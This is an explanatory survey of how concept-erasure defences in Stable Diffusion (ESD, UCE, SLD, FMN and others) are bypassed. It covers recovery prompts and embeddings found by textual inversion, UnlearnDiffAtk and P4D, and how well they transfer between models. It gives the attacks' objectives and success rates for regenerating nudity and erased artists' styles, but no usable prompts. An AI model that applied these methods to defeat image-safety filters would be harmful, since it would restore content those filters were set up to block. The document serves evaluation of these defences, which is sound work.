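# Transfer of recovery prompts across concept erasure methods

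## Erased image generators and how transfer between them is measured

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion generate pictures from written descriptions. They learn from very large collections of captioned web images, so they can also draw nudity, imitate a living artist or produce a convincing likeness of a real person. Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the way people run it, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Retraining on filtered images is an alternative, but it takes a lot of computation and may not remove the concept completely. The filtered training behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that 4,703 test prompts produced 417 images with exposed body parts from that model, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

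Researchers can search for unusual text that makes an erased model draw the missing concept. Text found using one erased model sometimes works on another, even one erased by a different method. This is called transfer, and it matters to developers who hope that keeping a model's weights private will prevent such searches. Transfer also hints at what the different erasure methods have in common, though how strong that evidence is depends on which part of the generator each method alters and on what exactly the success rate counts.

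### One prompt through Stable Diffusion v1.4

Most of the early experiments start from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model released in 2022. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository has separate folders for the tokenizer, the text encoder, the denoising network, the image autoencoder, the scheduler that sets the noise steps, and a safety checker that screens finished pictures. A developer can therefore alter one part and keep the rest.

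Given the prompt "a wheat field in the style of Van Gogh", the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary. It pads the list to a fixed length, which is 77 tokens according to *ACE* (Carter, 2025). The model then looks up each number in the token embedding table, which holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry. At this point the vector for "van" is the same whether "Gogh" or "driver" comes next.

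The text encoder adds context by turning the 77 looked-up vectors into 77 new ones, in which the vector for "Gogh" also depends on the words before it. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. According to CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, a model card for an earlier release in the same series, the developers used this encoder already trained and kept it fixed. Every model in the v1 series therefore starts out with the same encoder.

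The picture itself begins as random noise in a compressed form, called a latent. Over a few dozen steps a denoising network, the U-Net, predicts the noise in the latent and the scheduler removes some of it. The text reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. For each text vector $c_i$, a layer computes a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices. It computes queries from the current image features. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and keys of length $d$, the layer's output is

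$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The softmax term is the attention map, which sets how much each token contributes at each spot in the image, while the values carry what it contributes. A prompt can affect the image only through $W_k$ and $W_v$, so these two matrices are the natural place to break the link between a word and its image.

At every step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between them:

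$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)].$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, and $\alpha$ is a guidance scale above 1. After the last step, the image decoder converts the latent into an image eight times as tall and wide.

### Three kinds of erasure

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and intervention while the model runs. The third group includes guidance-based erasure.

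The best-known fine-tuning method is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced. It trains a copy of the U-Net, with weights $\theta$, against a frozen original with weights $\theta^*$. In each training step the copy produces a half-denoised image for the concept's name $c$. The frozen original then predicts the noise in that image twice, with the name and without it, and the two predictions give the copy its target:

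$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)].$$

The bracket is the difference that classifier-free guidance adds, but here it is subtracted. Suppose that at one point in the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it. At $\eta=1$, the copy must learn to predict $0.2-0.3=-0.1$ when given the name. Training minimises the squared distance to this target; *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full loss. A larger $\eta$ strengthens erasure but also does more damage. At $\eta=1$, ESD removed 83% of nudity cases and reduced classification accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%; at $\eta=10$, the figures were 92% and 34%.

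ESD comes in two variants that train separate sets of weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its inventors recommend it for artists' styles, where the erasure should depend on the artist's name being in the prompt. ESD-u trains only the U-Net's other layers, for concepts such as nudity that can appear without being mentioned in the prompt. Later papers are careless about this distinction. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), for example, describes ESD-u as training all parameters. A results column headed "ESD" can therefore refer to quite different models, so the variant is worth checking.

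Closed-form erasure dispenses with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute new matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ in under a minute. Their method, UCE, starts from a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. For each $c_i$ in $E$ the new matrix should give the output $v_i^*$ that the old one gave for a harmless substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. For each $c_j$ in $P$ it should give the same output as before. Adding up the squared errors for both wishes and setting the derivative to zero yields

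$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The first factor collects the outputs wanted for each input, and the inverse corrects for overlap among the inputs. The inverse exists only if the two sets together contain enough independent vectors, so the version of UCE in *Empty SPACE* (2026) adds a term that guarantees the inverse exists. In tests on ten object classes, a classifier assigned an average of 78.2% of images to the class being erased before erasure, 12.6% after ESD-u, and 2.6% after UCE. RECE, a successor to UCE, follows each edit of this kind with a search for an embedding that still evokes the concept, then edits out that embedding.

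SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) is guidance-based and touches no weights. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a third noise prediction at each step, for a text $c_S$ that lists unwanted content, and subtract a safety term $\gamma$ from the usual guidance towards the user's prompt $c_p$:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t)-\gamma],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,[\epsilon(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon(z_t)].$$

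The weight $\mu$ is set separately for each element of the latent. It is zero where the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the prediction for $c_S$ by a threshold $\lambda$ or more. Elsewhere it grows with the distance between the two, up to a cap of 1. (The printed equation has a maximum where the accompanying text describes a cap, but the text makes more sense.) A warm-up period delays the safety term to preserve the overall composition, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction. The four standard settings range from Weak, which applies the safety term after 15 steps, to Max, which applies it from the start with a much higher $\lambda$. On I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the unprotected model produced such images 39% of the time, compared with 29% under Weak and 9% under Max.

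Four more methods recur in the transfer experiments:

- FMN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, introduced, fine-tunes the U-Net until the attention maps for the concept's tokens shrink towards nothing.
- CA, by Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains the model to treat a target such as "Grumpy Cat" as a broader anchor such as "cat".
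- SPM, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leaves the original weights alone and adds small trained adapters whose strength depends on how closely the prompt matches the concept's name.
- A negative prompt puts a description of the unwanted content in place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so that each step moves away from it.

None of these methods alters the image decoder. The differences lie further up the pipeline.

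| Method | What it changes | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Token embeddings, text encoder, rest of the U-Net |
| ESD-u | U-Net layers outside cross-attention | Token embeddings, text encoder, cross-attention |
| FMN | U-Net, through a loss on the cross-attention maps | Token embeddings, text encoder |
| CA, usual form | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Token embeddings, text encoder, rest of the U-Net |
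| SPM | Adds adapters beside the existing weights | All original weights |
| UCE, RECE | Cross-attention projections | Token embeddings, text encoder, rest of the U-Net |
| SLD | Noise estimate at each sampling step | All weights |
| Negative prompt | The "empty prompt" half of guidance | All weights |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | U-Net |

AdvUnlearn is an exception in the table. It combines ESD's objective with training against adversarial prompts, and it was most robust when this training was applied to the text encoder instead of the U-Net. Kumari and colleagues also tried a variant of CA that tunes only the text embedding. It erased concepts about as well as their usual version, but small spelling mistakes in the prompt brought the concept back.

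Otherwise, erasure leaves the text encoder and token embeddings unchanged, which makes them an obvious candidate explanation when a recovery prompt transfers. Recent work largely follows this pattern. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) applies ESD-x, CA and UCE only to cross-attention weights in its comparison runs, and the survey of closed-form methods in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also describes them as editing the cross-attention projections.

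### Recovery inputs and the rates that describe them

In March 2023, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues presented erasure as a permanent change that even users with access to the model's weights could not undo. The same month, Kumari and colleagues reported that a model with Van Gogh's style removed could still generate some of his paintings from their titles, and said that someone might find a prompt for an erased concept by iterative optimisation.

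Such a search produces a recovery prompt, a sequence of ordinary tokens that makes an erased model generate the erased concept. It is often a short string placed before a normal prompt, and it may look like nonsense to a human reader. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) add noise to a picture of the erased concept and search for the text with which the erased model best predicts that noise.

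A recovery embedding does the same job one stage later in the pipeline, as a learned vector that replaces a word's row in the token embedding table. The attack on FMN in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) learns such an embedding for a new word on the erased model, using example images. Because the vector need not match any real token, users cannot type it into a text box. It can only transfer to models that accept external vectors and use a compatible encoder.

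Researchers search for a recovery prompt on one model, called the source model, and then try the prompt on a different one, called the target model. Four numbers describe the outcome.

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which a classifier finds the erased concept in the output.
- The no-attack rate is how often the target produces the concept from the unmodified prompts.
- The white-box rate is the success rate when the search ran on the target itself, with access to its weights.
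- Transfer gain is the success rate of the transferred inputs minus the target's no-attack rate, in percentage points.

An invented example shows why the no-attack rate matters. Models A, B and C each had the same concept erased by a different method. Each row gives the ASR of prompts from one source.

| Source of the prompts | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no-attack rate) | 5% | 20% | 70% |
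| A | 80% (white-box) | 45% | 75% |
| B | 30% | 85% (white-box) | 72% |
| C | 10% | 24% | 90% (white-box) |

The highest success rate for transferred prompts is 75%, for prompts from A used on C. But C draws the concept in 70% of attempts without a recovery prompt, so the gain is 5 points. Prompts from B succeed on A only 30% of the time, but that is a gain of 25 points. With 50 test prompts, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the 5-point gain on C could easily be due to chance.

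Transfer gains are hard to compare across models because the maximum possible gain differs. C can gain at most 30 points, while A can gain up to 95. The white-box rate helps put a gain in context. A search on C itself adds 20 points, and the prompts from A add a quarter of that. Transfer gain can also be negative, since a string that helps on the source may spoil a prompt that already worked on the target. It cannot be negative under Zhang and colleagues' definition of ASR, which is the share of prompts that succeed without an attack plus the share that the attack adds.

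No-attack rates also depend heavily on the prompts. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues asked an ESD-u model with "church" erased for 500 plain images of a church, and a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested an ESD model on the same class with 50 prompts written by a language model and got a no-attack rate of 14%. If a paper doesn't report a baseline, a figure from another paper therefore can't be used in its place.

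### The classifiers that decide what counts

Researchers usually measure nudity with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, because there are thousands of images to check. They must decide which parts count. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues counted several kinds, and warned that NudeNet too often reports male genitalia that are not there. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, so the same images would yield a different rate. NudeNet also gives each detection a confidence score. Lowering the cut-off counts more doubtful images as nude both with and without an attack, so the measured gain from the attack may rise or fall.

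For violence, drugs and other harmful subjects, researchers often use a second classifier, Q16. Schramowski and colleagues count an image as harmful if either classifier flags it. They estimate Q16's false-positive rate at roughly 9%, the share of images still flagged under SLD's Max setting. A no-attack rate of 9% under this rule may therefore mean that the model produced almost nothing harmful.

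Style is harder to judge. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues asked 13 participants how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five genuine works. Even real works by that artist averaged only 3.85 out of 5. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used a classifier with 129 style classes and reported results under two rules, one requiring Van Gogh to be the top prediction and the other requiring it to be among the top three. Both sets of figures below come from white-box attacks with the same 50 prompts.

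| Erased model | First guess: no attack → attack | Difference | First three: no attack → attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 32% | 30 | 16% → 76% | 60 |
| FMN | 10% → 56% | 46 | 32% → 90% | 58 |
| CA | 12% → 77% | 65 | 52% → 92% | 40 |
| UCE | 62% → 94% | 32 | 78% → 100% | 22 |

By raw ASR on the first guess, UCE looks about three times as vulnerable as ESD, but by the difference the two are level. Under the looser rule, ESD's difference doubles and it moves from last place to first, while CA falls from first to third because more than half of its unattacked images already pass. The 77% must be an error, since one image for each of 50 prompts can only give even percentages. The looser rule is defensible because the authors found the first guess too strict for images that plainly had the style. But the ranking of erasure methods changes with the rule, so it is weak evidence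 about the methods.

For objects, most studies use a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and count only its top prediction. Even before erasure, the classifier recognises only 15.6% of Stable Diffusion's cassette player images, compared with 99.6% of its French horn images, so a low ASR for cassette players may reflect the generator or the classifier more than the erasure. Partial erasure also makes results harder to interpret. ESD sometimes removed the crosses from churches but kept the buildings, and the result then depends on whether ResNet-50 still classifies the image as a church.

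The way images are counted can affect the result as much as the choice of classifier. Schramowski and colleagues drew ten images per prompt and reported both the average share of inappropriate images and the expected share for the worst of 25 prompts. For SLD at its Max setting, these were 9% and 60%. Similarly, a study that counts a recovery prompt as a success if any of several images shows the concept will report a higher ASR than a study that scores each image separately, even with the same prompts and models.

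## Tests on the unerased model and on other Stable Diffusion versions in 2023

The first reported transfer was from erased models back to the original model. In August 2023, Pham and colleagues at New York University released *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, which tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4: ESD, FMN, CA, UCE, SLD, negative prompts and Selective Amnesia (SA). SA fine-tunes the model to draw a substitute for the erased concept, such as clowns in place of Brad Pitt. The researchers learned recovery embeddings on the erased models, then tried some of them on the original v1.4, which also drew the erased concept.

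### From erased models back to the original

The search uses textual inversion, a technique that people normally use to add an object or style of their own to a model from a few pictures. It creates a new word and adjusts only that word's vector $v$, keeping every weight fixed. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to example images of the erased concept and looks for the vector that best helps the erased model predict the noise:

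$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)\big\|^2.$$

Here $c_v$ is the encoded prompt containing the new word. For a style, the new word replaces the artist's name after "A painting in the style of".

This worked on models with altered weights but not on guidance-based erasure, which also steers the image away from the concept at every step. For negative prompts, Pham and colleagues instead looked for a vector whose guided prediction matches what ordinary guidance would give for the concept's name. They used a similar objective for SLD, with an approximation of its accumulated safety term. Averaged over ten object classes, the share of images that a classifier assigned to the erased class rose from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD, from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE, and from 23.0% to 79.5% for SLD at its Medium setting. The share was 77.9% for the unerased model.

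Those are white-box rates. The evidence for transfer is much more limited: sample images in Van Gogh's style, which the original model generated with embeddings from ESD, FMN, SA and SLD-Medium. The paper gives no success rate for transfer and shows no other concept. The same figure includes two bar charts, but they measure how well the embeddings reproduce a concept and combine with other text on the erased models.

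All four source models also kept the original model's token embeddings, text encoder and U-Net layers other than cross-attention. For Van Gogh, the researchers used ESD-x, which fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, and they limited FMN and SA to the same layers for artistic styles. SLD changes no weights. The images show that an embedding can still work after the cross-attention weights change, but they don't cover a model like ESD-u, which changes other layers instead.

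The new word replaces "Van Gogh" in the prompt, so the style has to come from the embedding. In this respect, the design is better than that of many later tests.

### Remapped, blocked or taught again

In the early version of the paper, Pham and colleagues took the result as further evidence that erasure is "merely remapping the concept in token space". The version published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, has a weaker conclusion in the same place: erasure suppresses the concept when the input is the concept's own text, so "some degree of input filtering" is going on. (Its introduction still describes the concepts as remapped.)

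It seems more likely that the original model already produced Van Gogh's style from many vectors, and that erasure blocked only some of them, than that erasure moved the style to a new vector. The vector that recovers the style after erasure also produces it in the original model. If erasure had moved the style there, the vector should have produced something else before.

*Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) used textual inversion to learn 50 embeddings for Van Gogh's style. Their cosine similarities to the embedding of his name centred on zero, about as expected for random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *SuMa* (2025) reports repeated rounds of textual inversion on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The first four rounds produced embeddings with significant information about every concept tested, and Van Gogh's style seemed to run out only in the fifth. These embeddings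 are not all independent, though, since removing the subspace spanned by the first three was enough to disable the later ones.

A more serious worry is that the embedding might itself introduce the style. Textual inversion is designed to add things to models, and the example images contain exactly what erasure was supposed to remove. Even if ESD had removed Van Gogh's style, the search might still find a vector that describes it using what was left, such as swirling strokes, thick paint and strong blues and yellows. That vector would also work on the original model, which can draw all of those things. The embedding should therefore transfer to the original whether it recovered the old concept or rebuilt the style from other features. Transfer is evidence only against the idea that the embedding exploits some quirk of the erased weights, because the original doesn't have that quirk.

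Pham and colleagues tested whether textual inversion teaches a model new concepts, using two experiments that involve no erasure. They first tried it on four film characters after searching for each in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared there many times, Gwen Stacy rarely, and Spider-Man 2099 not at all, since the film that introduced him came out after the dataset. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two. The researchers also trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zero. Textual inversion for zero worked worse on the model trained without it.

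This is good evidence that an embedding cannot supply everything, though the evidence is weaker for Van Gogh. Both results are again sample images, and "worse" could still mean partly successful. A superhero's costume has details that a model can't infer, while a painting style may be easier to put together from parts.

The object experiments seem to offer another check on whether the example images alone could teach the concept. If they could, textual inversion should have worked on both ESD and FMN, but it raised the share of recognised churches from 0.8% to 87.4% on ESD and left it at 0.0% on FMN. However, that FMN model also generated poor images of unrelated things, so it may have been too damaged to generate a church from any input. A more direct test, which Pham and colleagues did not run, would take an embedding learned on an erased model and use it in a model that has the same text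 encoder but was never trained on Van Gogh's paintings.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, searched for starting noise instead of text. They took pictures of an erased concept and worked backwards to the noise from which the erased model would generate them. The models reproduced the pictures closely, which the researchers took as a sign that erasure had removed only a textual stand-in for the concept. A close copy proves little on its own, because starting noise holds far more numbers than a word vector and could carry much of the picture itself. The researchers therefore also checked how likely the noise was, and found some overlap with the noise for a reference set of images.

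### UnlearnDiffAtk's objective

In October 2023, Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for a recovery prompt instead of an embedding. They start from the observation that a diffusion model can act as a classifier. To decide which of several prompts describes a picture $x$, add noise to the picture and see which prompt helps the model most in predicting that noise. Write the erased model's average error with prompt $c$ as

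$$L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2.$$

If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a candidate prompt $c'$ is

$$p(c'\mid x)=\frac{e^{-L(c')}}{\sum_j e^{-L(c_j)}},$$

where the sum includes $c'$ itself. The attack takes a picture of the erased concept as $x$ and looks for the $c'$ with the highest probability. That seems to require a list of rival prompts, but the rivals drop out. Dividing through gives

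$$\frac{1}{p(c'\mid x)}=1+e^{L(c')}\sum_{c_j\neq c'}e^{-L(c_j)}.$$

For any fixed set of rivals, the sum on the right is constant, so the best $c'$ is the one with the smallest $L(c')$. Zhang, Jia and colleagues reach the same objective through an upper bound, but this factorisation makes the bound unnecessary.

The search uses the loss from textual inversion but is restricted to real tokens. It adjusts token vectors by gradient descent and maps them back to entries in the vocabulary. For each test prompt, it produces a separate short string and puts it before the unchanged prompt.

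This search uses the unerased model only to generate the target pictures in the main experiments. The source of the pictures made little difference. Against an ESD model with nudity erased, the white-box rate was 76.05% with pictures from v1.4 and 73.94% with pictures from v2.1.

### Prompts from ESD on six other models

To test transfer, Zhang, Jia and colleagues took the prompts they had found against that ESD model, which was based on v1.4, and ran them on v1.4, v2.0 and v2.1, both unerased and with FMN applied. They chose FMN because its code suited the newer versions better than ESD's did. They did the same with prompts from P4D, a rival attack that uses the original model as a guide. The last column gives the target's no-attack rate where the paper reports one.

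| Target model | UnlearnDiffAtk prompts | P4D prompts | No-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 90.27% | 84.07% | Not reported |
| SD v2.0 | 42.48% | 38.94% | Not reported |
| SD v2.1 | 54.87% | 46.02% | Not reported |
| FMN v1.4 | 81.69% | 83.80% | 88.03% |
| FMN v2.0 | 39.44% | 40.84% | Not reported |
| FMN v2.1 | 49.30% | 47.18% | Not reported |

Only the FMN v1.4 row allows a transfer gain to be calculated, and the gain is negative, at −6.3 points for UnlearnDiffAtk and −4.2 for P4D. FMN generates nudity for 88% of the prompts (125 of 142) without any attack, so the 82% ASR (116 of 142) for UnlearnDiffAtk does not indicate strong transfer. The drop between the two is small enough to be due to chance. FMN also had little room for a gain, since even a search on FMN itself reached only 97.89%, about 10 points above the no-attack rate.

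FMN probably does badly on nudity because it targets only the tokens that name the concept, and many I2P prompts produce nude images without mentioning nudity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who invented FMN, found that the choice of tokens matters. They could erase "airplane" through the word's own tokens, but not through tokens they had learned from pictures of airplanes.

The gains for FMN on v2.0 and v2.1 are unknown. The v1.4 baseline of 88.03% can't substitute for baselines on those versions, because the underlying models differ in how readily they generate nudity.

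The tests on unerased models have a similar problem. Each recovery prompt from Zhang, Jia and colleagues still contains the original request, which an unerased model can just follow. They write that the ordinary model could generate the unwanted content from their test prompts. If so, v1.4 should have had a no-attack rate near 100%, and 90.27% would be a small drop. The few Van Gogh images from Pham and colleagues are better evidence about transfer to the original model, because the new word had replaced the artist's name in those prompts.

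The percentages also suggest that the top and bottom halves of the table cover different prompts. The FMN rates match whole numbers of prompts out of 142, the full set of nudity prompts. The rates for unerased models match whole numbers out of 113 (90.27% is 102 of 113), the number of prompts ESD blocked without an attack. Small differences between SD v2.0 and FMN v2.0, for example, therefore mean little.

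### Why version 2.0 resists more

All the prompts did worst on v2.0 and its FMN version. Zhang, Jia and colleagues attribute this to v2.0's training data. The developers had used a strict filter to remove explicit images from it, so the model learned little explicit content that a prompt could recover.

But v2.0 also differs from v1.4 in its text encoder, OpenCLIP, which its developers trained separately. A string chosen for its effect on one encoder may have a quite different effect on another. Version 2.1 helps separate the effects of the encoder and the filtering, because it has the same encoder as v2.0 but was trained further with a looser filter. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts succeeded in 62 of 113 cases on v2.1, compared with 48 on v2.0. The encoder cannot account for that difference, so filtering probably matters. The larger drop from v1.4 to v2.1 could come from either the encoder or the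 filtering.

The drop may also come mostly from a lower no-attack rate rather than resistance to transferred recovery prompts. In the count by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, v2.0 produced about half as many images with exposed body parts as v1.4, and the ASR on v2.0 is also about half that on v1.4. This comparison is rough because the prompt sets differ.

### Random text as a control

As a control, Zhang, Jia and colleagues also put random text instead of an optimised string in front of each nudity prompt and gave the combined prompt to the ESD model.

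| Input to the ESD model | ASR | Prompts out of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 20.42% | 29 |
| Random text in front | 57.75% | 82 |
| P4D | 69.71% | 99 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05% | 108 |

Random text produced a gain of 37 points, two-thirds of the gain from the optimised search. The search succeeded on 26 more prompts than random text did, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. But most of the success on this model did not depend on finding a particular string.

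One explanation is that ESD's erasure is sensitive to context, because anything placed in front of a prompt shifts the text encoder's vectors for all later tokens away from those used in ESD's training. Another is repetition, because the random text had 40 tries per prompt, to match the 40 steps of the optimised search. If one success in 40 was enough, and every string had the same chance on every prompt, a 2.1% chance per string would produce this result. The paper also reports a 14.01% success rate for random changes to the starting noise, but this is an average over all tries, so it can't show how often at least one of 40 would have succeeded.

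If random text works mainly by shifting the context, a recovery prompt from another model could work on ESD for the same reason, without carrying anything specific to the concept, and a transfer gain of 30 points would be unremarkable. If random text works mainly through repetition, a transferred prompt that succeeds on its first try is much more impressive than it seems from the 57.75%. To find out, researchers would have to try random strings of the same length on the target model, with as many attempts as the transferred prompts get. The version-transfer experiment has no such control, so even a positive gain there would not have shown that the prompts carried anything specific about nudity.

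## From a fine-tuned model to guidance-based ones, 2023 and 2024

The researchers who developed P4D, the rival attack in those experiments, also tested transfer more broadly. Besides sending prompts to hosted services, they tried prompts found against ESD on guidance-based models, and the reverse. Prompts found against ESD nearly always worked on SLD at its Max setting, while prompts found against SLD rarely worked on ESD. Much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the prompts.

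### P4D's objective

P4D is short for Prompting4Debugging, because its inventors meant it as a tool for developers to test their own models. It runs the original model and the protected model side by side. The original, with weights $\theta$, receives an ordinary prompt $P$ for the unwanted content. The protected model, with weights $\theta'$, receives a candidate prompt $p$. Both predict the noise in the same latent, and the search looks for the $p$ that brings the predictions closest together:

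$$L(p)=\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,P)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,p)\|^2.$$

In the earlier ESD example, the original model predicted 0.5 at one point in the latent when given the concept's name, and ESD trained its copy to predict −0.1. P4D searches for other text that makes the copy predict 0.5 again. If the two models' predictions matched at every step, both would produce the same image.

The candidate must consist of real tokens, so the search keeps both a set of freely adjustable vectors and the token embeddings nearest to them. It computes the loss with the real tokens but applies the resulting correction to the adjustable vectors. Small corrections can then add up until a vector is closer to a different token.

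P4D is slower than UnlearnDiffAtk, which doesn't need the original model during the search. When Zhang and colleagues timed the two attacks, P4D took 34.7 minutes per prompt and UnlearnDiffAtk took 26.3.

P4D has two variants. P4D-N discards the original prompt and builds a new one of fixed length. P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts new tokens at regular intervals, so a target model may still be responding to the original words.

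The researchers started with 854 nudity prompts from I2P and generated three images for each. For each protected model, they kept the prompts that produced nudity at least once on plain Stable Diffusion and never on the protected model. That left 361 prompts for ESD, 204 for SLD-Max, 112 for SLD-Strong (the next setting down) and 209 for a model with a negative prompt. An attack succeeded if NudeNet flagged any of three new images, and people checked the flagged images. Filtering the prompts this way sets the success rate without an attack to zero on the source model, but not necessarily on the other models.

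### Searching with the guidance switched off

For a guidance-based model, the prediction in P4D's objective normally includes the correction away from unwanted content. The P4D paper also tests leaving the correction out during the search and restoring it for image generation. The table gives the ASR on the guided models from the paper's first set of results.

| Search | Guided model | Guidance on during search | Guidance off during search | Difference in points |
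|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D-N | SLD-Max | 27.94% | 44.12% | 16.2 |
| P4D-N | SLD-Strong | 34.82% | 50.89% | 16.1 |
| P4D-N | Negative prompt | 27.75% | 30.14% | 2.4 |
| P4D-K | SLD-Max | 42.16% | 42.16% | 0 |
| P4D-K | SLD-Strong | 38.39% | 42.86% | 4.5 |
| P4D-K | Negative prompt | 21.53% | 33.97% | 12.4 |

A later version of the results has slightly different figures. For P4D-N on SLD-Max, it gives 25.67% with guidance on during the search and 40.98% with it off.

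The inventors call this effect "information obfuscation". The name refers to obfuscated gradients, a known problem in which a defence seems strong only because it gives the attacker's search poor directions. They suggest that guidance restricts which text the search can explore, and so hides prompts that would have worked.

This is also transfer, because SLD without its safety term is Stable Diffusion v1.4. The search ran on the unprotected model, and the prompts then worked on the guided one. For P4D-N on SLD-Max, the unguided search succeeded for 90 of the 204 prompts and the white-box search for 57. Transfer can therefore exceed the white-box success rate, at least when guidance interferes with the search. But this advantage disappears for P4D-K on SLD-Max, and for P4D-N on the negative-prompt model it is five prompts out of 209.

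The protected model also had some influence on these searches. At intervals, P4D used it to generate an image and kept the candidate whose image most resembled the original model's. An attacker without access to the protected model could not make that selection.

Simple changes to the prompt also worked fairly well on SLD-Max. Shuffling the original prompt's words succeeded 32.35% of the time, and inserting random tokens succeeded 28.43% of the time. The unguided P4D-N search beat shuffling by only 12 percentage points. On ESD, it beat shuffling by about 40 points (54.29% against 13.85%), so the search contributed far more there.

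Information obfuscation can also make a new defence look better than it is. Prompting4Debugging tested a defence that adds the recovery prompts P4D had found to the negative prompt. The defence halved P4D-K's ASR, from 20.36% to 10.05%, when the search ran with guidance on. With guidance off during the search, the ASR fell only from 32.46% to 23.44%.

### The transfer matrix

In the transfer test, the successful prompts for each protected model were tried on the other three and on plain Stable Diffusion. The table shows the results for P4D-N. The number of prompts in each row can be calculated from the percentages, and it matches the success counts for searches with guidance off.

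| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Tried on ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt | Plain SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 196 | 100% | 94.90% | 96.94% | 62.24% | 81.12% |
| SLD-Max | 90 | 17.78% | 100% | 83.33% | 31.11% | 55.56% |
| SLD-Strong | 57 | 19.30% | 71.93% | 100% | 17.54% | 47.37% |
| Negative prompt | 63 | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | 100% | 90.48% |

Each model scores 100% on its own prompts because the test included only successful prompts. The white-box success rates are much lower. P4D-N found a working prompt for 196 of ESD's 361 starting prompts. Of those 196, 186 also worked on SLD-Max, or 52% of the original 361. In the other direction, searching on SLD-Max produced a prompt that worked on ESD for 16 of 204 starting prompts, or 8%.

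The successes don't depend much on lucky starting noise, though they are less repeatable on ESD than on SLD-Max. When retried on its source model with ten new random seeds, a P4D-N prompt produced nudity with an average of 9.6 seeds on SLD-Max and 7.4 on ESD.

### Why the transfer was lopsided

The missing no-attack rates explain part of the difference between 94.90% and 17.78%. They can be partly reconstructed for ESD's prompts, because ESD and both SLD models use v1.4 and went through the same filter. Plain Stable Diffusion drew nudity for all 361 prompts that ESD blocked. SLD-Max blocked only 204 of the prompts for which plain Stable Diffusion drew nudity, so at least 157 of ESD's 361 prompts (43%) must have produced nudity on SLD-Max without any attack. By the same reasoning, at least 249 (69%) did so on SLD-Strong.

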